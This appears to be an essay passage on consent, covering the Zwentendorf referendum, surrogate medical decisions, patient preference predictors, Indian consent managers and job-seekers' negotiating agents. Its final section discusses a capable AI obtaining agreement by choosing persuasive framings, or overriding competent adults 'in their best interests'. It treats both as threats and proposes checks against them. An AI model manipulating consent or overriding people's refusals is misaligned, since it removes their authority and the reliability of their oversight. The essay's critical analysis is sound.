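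Stone and Mittelstadt give a deeper reason not to rely on polls. A poll measures whether people believe someone's power is acceptable, which can differ from whether it is. People become less willing to question an institution as it becomes part of daily life, and believing that algorithms are objective can reassure them further. If polls were the test, a company could win approval by making its products hard to live without.

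Buying or using AI products is an even poorer measure of consent. Someone who uses a chatbot for homework has not agreed to the creation of superintelligence, and someone who gives up every AI product would still bear its risks, because those risks affect everyone.

In 1978 Austria held a referendum on whether to start up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and 50.5% of voters said no. The station never opened, and parliament banned nuclear power. The government had asked the public a specific question before anything irreversible had happened, and it accepted the answer even though it had already paid for the plant. A consultation like the one proposed for British employers would not meet that standard, because the organisation could hear the refusal and proceed anyway.

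The narrow margin in Austria raises the question of how strong buy-in must be. If 50.5% had voted yes, it would be hard to call that strong. Many constitutions require more than a simple majority for changes that are difficult to reverse, and legislators could do the same here by requiring, say, a two-thirds vote in parliament or a referendum with a minimum turnout. A high threshold would protect a cautious minority, but it would also let that minority block something most people wanted.

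Austria's vote could not bind its neighbours, and Czech reactors later started up near its border. A country that refused superintelligence on its own would be like the single call-centre worker, because developers could build it elsewhere and the country would still face the risks. The few countries able to build such systems could refuse together, as the 200 staff could, but people everywhere else would depend on that decision without a vote in it.

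## Consent given by a representative or a software agent

In *proxy consent*, an authorised person or software agent gives or refuses consent on another person's behalf. Parents do this for children, and relatives do it for unconscious patients. Software could now do the same for adults who can decide for themselves but lack the time to read everything that organisations ask them to accept.

### How relatives decide for patients

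A patient in a coma can neither accept nor refuse a ventilator, so doctors turn to a *surrogate*, usually a spouse or another close relative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* sets out the steps, in order, that most lawyers and ethicists accept. If the patient left written instructions, known as an *advance directive*, the surrogate follows them. If not, the surrogate uses *substituted judgement*, trying to decide as the patient would have. The surrogate decides by the patient's *best interests*, meaning what would be good for them, only if nobody knows enough about the patient's values or the patient was never able to decide.

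The two standards can lead to opposite decisions. If a Jehovah's Witness who has always refused blood transfusions arrives at a hospital unconscious, a surrogate using substituted judgement would refuse a transfusion, while one asking what a reasonable patient would want would probably accept it.

Substituted judgement is harder to apply when the patient has changed. A woman who prized her intellect may have written that she did not want doctors to prolong her life if she developed dementia. Now she has dementia, has forgotten that conviction, and enjoys gardening and music. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave authority to her earlier self, because only that self could run her life by her own convictions. Agnieszka Jaworska argues that a patient who still values something, such as her family, keeps her authority even if she needs help to act on that value.

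Relatives also predict patients' wishes badly. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a review of 16 studies covering 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs. Researchers asked patients whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation in imagined emergencies, then asked their surrogates to guess the answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than next of kin chosen by law.

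Evidence is mixed on whether surrogates judge a patient's preferences more accurately after discussing them with the patient. Some studies found no improvement, but in a 1994 study covered by a later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, surrogates who had had this discussion were on average 29% more accurate. Across the studies in that review, surrogates agreed with patients from 33% to 100% of the time, with a median of 71%.

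Relatives also tend to overestimate how well they know a person's wishes. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, analysed answers from 667 people aged 50 or over in Switzerland. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's end-of-life wishes rather well or very well, but between 35% and 81% of answers were correct, depending on the question. People who felt sure were right more often than those who did not.

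All these studies compare guesses with what healthy or conscious people say about imagined situations. Nobody can check whether a patient in a coma would still give the same answer.

### Predicting a patient's wishes with AI

Shalowitz and colleagues also tested using the same rule for every patient, which was to predict that they would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate. In the scenarios where the two could be compared, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. These scenarios were probably easier than average, which would explain why both did so well.

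*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Georg Starke and colleagues, presents the first predictor trained with machine learning. They used data from 1,811 people in the same Swiss survey to predict who would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. Their models were right up to 70.6% of the time, more often than the participants' partners. However, 63.3% of people in Meier and colleagues' sample wanted resuscitation, so always guessing "yes" would have been only slightly less accurate.

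*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a *personalised patient preference predictor*, or P4. Developers would further train a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on one patient's emails, medical records and other writing. Doctors and relatives could then ask it what the patient would want. The proposal responds to critics who think that predicting a patient's choice from the choices of people of similar age and background fails to respect the patient as an individual.

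Nobody has yet built and formally tested the personalised patient preference predictor (P4) in this form. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues support the idea with an experiment in which researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind simulated 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. This means the simulations were less than 85% accurate. For example, if people repeated 80% of their answers, the simulations would have matched 68%. The questions were about social attitudes, not treatment.

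Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, doubts that the experiment supports the P4, because the researchers gave the model each interview to read instead of training it on the person's writing. Marchegiani's main objection is a dilemma. If a patient's messages show what the patient wanted, the family can read the messages. If they do not, the model fills the gap with patterns from the general population but still sounds like the patient. Training also discards context, such as whether a remark was a joke or was made twenty years ago. Marchegiani would instead use AI to find the patient's relevant statements and show them word for word, with their dates and sources.

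Marchegiani's search tool suits a patient who once wrote plainly about life support. The dilemma is weaker for a patient who never did but left hundreds of small clues, such as how they weighed risk and pain in earlier illnesses. No single clue would settle the matter, but together they might improve a prediction. Experiments can test whether they do.

Earp and colleagues want relatives and doctors to remain responsible for the decision and to treat the P4 as one more piece of evidence. Critics reply that a distressed family will find it hard to reject a numerical prediction. Among 26 experienced surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 supported predictors in general, but surrogates wanted to decide how doctors used them. Some feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care.

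Another difficulty is deciding which wishes to predict. A patient terrified of needles might have refused an injection they knew they needed. Earp and colleagues think the P4 should follow the patient's deeper values and recommend the injection. But the designers then have to judge which wishes are deeper, and the patient cannot correct them.

Even a perfect prediction that someone would consent is not consent. Doctors rely on substituted judgement because they cannot ask the patient, but an employer can ask its staff. If a model predicted with 95% accuracy which call-centre workers would accept voice scoring, the employer would know whom to ask first but would not have anyone's permission. It also could not tell from the prediction whether a worker would accept willingly or out of fear.

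### Representatives for personal data

A *fiduciary* is someone who must put another person's interests before their own, as a lawyer must for a client. The American legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating companies that hold large amounts of personal data as *information fiduciaries*. Solove's duty of loyalty rests on a similar idea. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that the directors of such companies already owe duties to shareholders, whose income may depend on exploiting users. Members of Congress have introduced bills along these lines, but none has passed.

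An independent representative avoids that conflict, because it does not want the data. California's privacy law allows people to appoint an *authorised agent* to tell businesses to stop selling their data, or to ask them to delete it or provide a copy. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, already runs an app called Permission Slip that sends such requests for its users. Since 2023 the law has also covered employees and job applicants, and it forbids employers to retaliate against them for using their rights. But an agent can exercise only the rights that the law gives, so it cannot order an employer to stop monitoring someone's work.

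India is setting up a system of *consent managers* under its Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. A consent manager is a registered company through which people can give, review and withdraw consent to many organisations in one place. The rules require it to act as a fiduciary for the person and to avoid conflicts of interest with the organisations that want the data. The act also calls any organisation that decides how to use personal data a "data fiduciary", so an employer is a data fiduciary even though it does not owe its staff the loyalty a lawyer owes a client.

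Companies have been able to apply to register as consent managers in India since 13 November 2026 (Verma, *DPDP Dilemma*, 2026). They must have a net worth of at least 20 million rupees (IANS, *Personal data protection*, 2026). However, the Data Protection Board, which would register them, had no chair or members as of 14 November, an official told Hindustan Times (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026). The wider duties and penalties under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act begin only on 13 May 2027 (Rijo, *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*, 2026).

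Indians already use a narrower version for financial records. Since 2021, *account aggregators* licensed by the central bank have passed bank data to lenders when a customer agrees. LiveLaw's *One Function, Two Rulebooks* (2026) discusses how their role overlaps with that of consent managers. A borrower who uses an aggregator can see which lender has access and withdraw that access. This is an improvement on a paper form, but a lender can still reject an applicant who shares nothing.

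Consent managers may do even less for workers and some benefit claimants. The act lets employers use personal data for employment purposes without consent, and lets the state do so to provide certain benefits. A consent manager would have no request to refuse in these settings, where refusing often has the worst consequences.

### Singh's proposal for software agents

Consent managers carry out decisions that people have made, but a software agent could also make those decisions. The computer scientist Munindar Singh published a plan for research on this, *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022), before AI agents were in wide use. Singh argues that an agent acting for one person often affects others and should obtain their consent. For example, before Alice's agent posts a photograph of her with friends, it should get permission from the friends, whose own agents might answer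 for them.

Singh wants agents to represent what makes consent valid, so that they can reason about it instead of treating it as a ticked box. The criteria fall into three groups, which Singh adapts from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas:

- **Objective:** the consent is an observable act, and nobody coerced the person.
- **Subjective:** the person is mentally fit, means to consent, pays attention, and has true beliefs about the relevant facts.
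- **Practical:** the consent meets legal requirements such as a minimum age, and the party receiving it neither misleads nor subjugates the person.

Courts usually assess whether consent was valid once something has gone wrong, but an agent would have to do so before acting. If Alice's agent had reason to think that a friend agreed only because Alice was their boss, it should not post the photograph.

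Singh does not build such an agent, and leaves the hardest criteria undefined. A program can check someone's age against a record, but it has no comparable way to detect subjugation. Singh also asks whether it is right to obtain consent from someone desperate, but does not answer. Ethicists have debated Wertheimer's cases for decades without agreeing, so a programmer would have to choose a position.

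It is also unclear whether the validity of consent depends on the user's state of mind or the agent's. In a plain-language summary, Singh says that agents should grant valid consent to each other on behalf of their users. But if an agent reads every word of a notice while its user is asleep, only the agent has paid attention to it. Under a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, two software agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The GDPR is stricter, because it requires a specific and informed sign of the person's own wishes, and it does not mention agents.

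### A job seeker's agent

Suppose a woman who has been out of work for eight months uses an agent to apply for 40 jobs. She tells it that she prefers human interviewers, does not want companies to train AI on her face or voice, and wants employers to delete recordings quickly. One employer screens applicants with recorded interviews that software scores. Her agent reads the employer's notice and negotiates with the screening system.

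| Term in the employer's notice | What her agent asks for | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The software vendor may train its products on the recording | Remove this term | Yes |
| The employer keeps the recording for three years | Delete it after six months | Yes |
| The employer may pass scores to related companies | Ask her first | Yes |
| Software scores the interview | A human interviewer | No |
| Software alone may reject an applicant | A person reviews each rejection | No |

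The agent has fixed several of the usual problems with consent. It read the whole notice, which she probably would not have done, since reading all 40 notices at ten minutes each would have taken her nearly seven hours. It answered the fortieth notice as carefully as the first, so fatigue from repeated requests is not a problem. It also won three concessions that few applicants would have thought to ask for.

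The employer conceded terms it cared little about but refused to change the scoring. The applicant needs the work, so she tells her agent to accept. Her decision is better informed than it would have been, but she must still accept the software or lose the interview. On Wertheimer's test, her consent is valid with or without the agent. If she already worked there and the employer threatened to dismiss her for refusing, the agent would deliver her refusal faster, but she would still lose her job.

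The agent can explain every sentence of the notice, but it cannot explain how the software turns a pause into a low score unless the employer or vendor discloses this.

The agent can make refusing a little easier because it can search more widely than she can. If six of the 40 employers offer a human interview, it can apply to those first. Employers might also drop a term that many agents refuse. But each applicant who needs a job has a reason to tell their agent to give in if necessary, and an employer that expects this can wait for the agents to accept.

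The employer's system could also refuse every request once and record which agents then accept its terms. The employer could use this to identify desperate applicants and offer them lower pay or other worse terms. An applicant's agent would therefore have to keep her instructions secret and be designed not to yield in a recognisable pattern. An employer could also mark down applicants whose agents bargain. To prevent that, whoever ranks the applicants should not see the negotiation, just as managers should not see who opted out of monitoring.

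Her instructions will not cover everything. If a notice mentions software that infers health from a voice, the agent has to predict what she thinks of it, as the P4 would for a patient. If each of the 40 notices contains 12 terms and the agent is right about her wishes 95% of the time, it would get 24 of the 480 decisions wrong. Unlike an unconscious patient, she can answer questions, so a well-designed agent would ask about the terms it was least sure of. But if it asked too often, she would be back to clicking through requests.

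### Whom the agent serves

Hospitals don't usually appoint the relative who decides for a patient, but job seekers may have less independent help. Many job sites earn money from employers and could offer applicants a free software agent. If a site earns more with each completed application, it has a reason to set the agent to accept automated scoring by default. The same vendor might even sell the employer's screening system and supply the applicant's agent.

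An applicant could learn a lot about her agent's loyalty by finding out who pays for it, who chose its defaults and who can read her instructions. She would find it much harder to detect a slight tendency to concede, because conceding may have been sensible in any single case. An auditor could detect it by running the agent in thousands of simulated negotiations with identical instructions and checking whether it concedes more to employers that pay its developer. India's conflict-of-interest rule for consent managers deals with ownership and management, and a similar rule for agents would also need tests like this.

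Even a loyal agent does not make an applicant the employer's equal, because a large employer can pay for a more capable system and learns from every applicant, while each applicant negotiates rarely. A union or a public employment service could narrow the gap by supplying a good agent to everyone. It could also see, across many negotiations, which terms employers never concede, and lawmakers could then set mandatory limits on some of those terms.

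### When the AI can predict the answer it will get

Everything so far assumes that the person's answer is at least partly independent of the organisation that asks. A surgeon who proposes an operation cannot be sure what the patient will say. An AI much more capable than the person might know the answer in advance, and how each way of asking would change it. It could then get the person to agree without lying or threatening, by choosing an accurate explanation of the proposal that it knew would persuade them.

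Even crude changes in wording have large effects. In the French cookie experiment, rewording the buttons changed many people's answers, although the designers knew nothing about those individuals.

In *Consent across power differentials*, a 2024 post on the AI Alignment Forum, AI safety researcher Ramana Kumar asks how to respect the wishes of someone over whom you have a great deal of control. This is difficult because you can influence any sign of what they want, even without meaning to. For example, parents who try to respect a child's wishes may notice that the child wants whatever the parents suggest, and that the parents chose the surroundings in which those wishes formed. The child's wishes then cannot serve as an independent check on the parents.

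One possible answer is to do what the person would have wanted without the AI's influence. This resembles substituted judgement, and it faces a version of the baseline problem. Whatever an AI adviser says affects what the person chooses, and so does saying nothing, so there is no uninfluenced choice to reconstruct.

Another approach is to ask people afterwards whether they are glad they agreed. Doctors sometimes learn from patients this way, but a system able to shape the first answer could shape the second too. The case of the woman with dementia shows a further difficulty, since a person may sincerely endorse a life she would once have rejected.

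The AI could also stop asking for consent and act in people's best interests. Doctors do this as a last resort, for patients whose wishes nobody can find out. Doing it to competent adults would take away their authority just because someone else had become better at persuading them. Patients who know much less than their doctors can still refuse treatment, and a larger gap in ability does not justify treating a refusal differently.

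Limiting the AI's control over the question is more promising. People other than the system's developers could write the request in advance and fix its wording, so the system could not tailor it to each person. They could also put the same proposal to randomly chosen groups in several fair wordings. If 70% of people agreed under one wording and 30% under another, the answers would mostly reflect the wording, and nobody should treat them as permission. If about the same share agreed each time, the answers would be better evidence of what people wanted. The test would fail if the AI had already spent years shaping people's views, so people would need to set these rules before they came to rely on it.

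Kumar's example of the child suggests another test. Good parents influence their children constantly, and people judge them partly by whether the child grows up able to disagree with them. An AI could be judged similarly, by whether people who have used it for a year are more or less able to spot its mistakes, find other advice and turn down its suggestions. A system that left its users less able to refuse would weaken the consent it relied on.

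Neither test would show that consent was valid in a particular case. They could show that consent was unreliable, which would be enough reason not to let it authorise anything irreversible. A person can withdraw from a bad monitoring scheme with some difficulty, but may be unable to take back control of their finances or medical care from a system that can predict and redirect every attempt.
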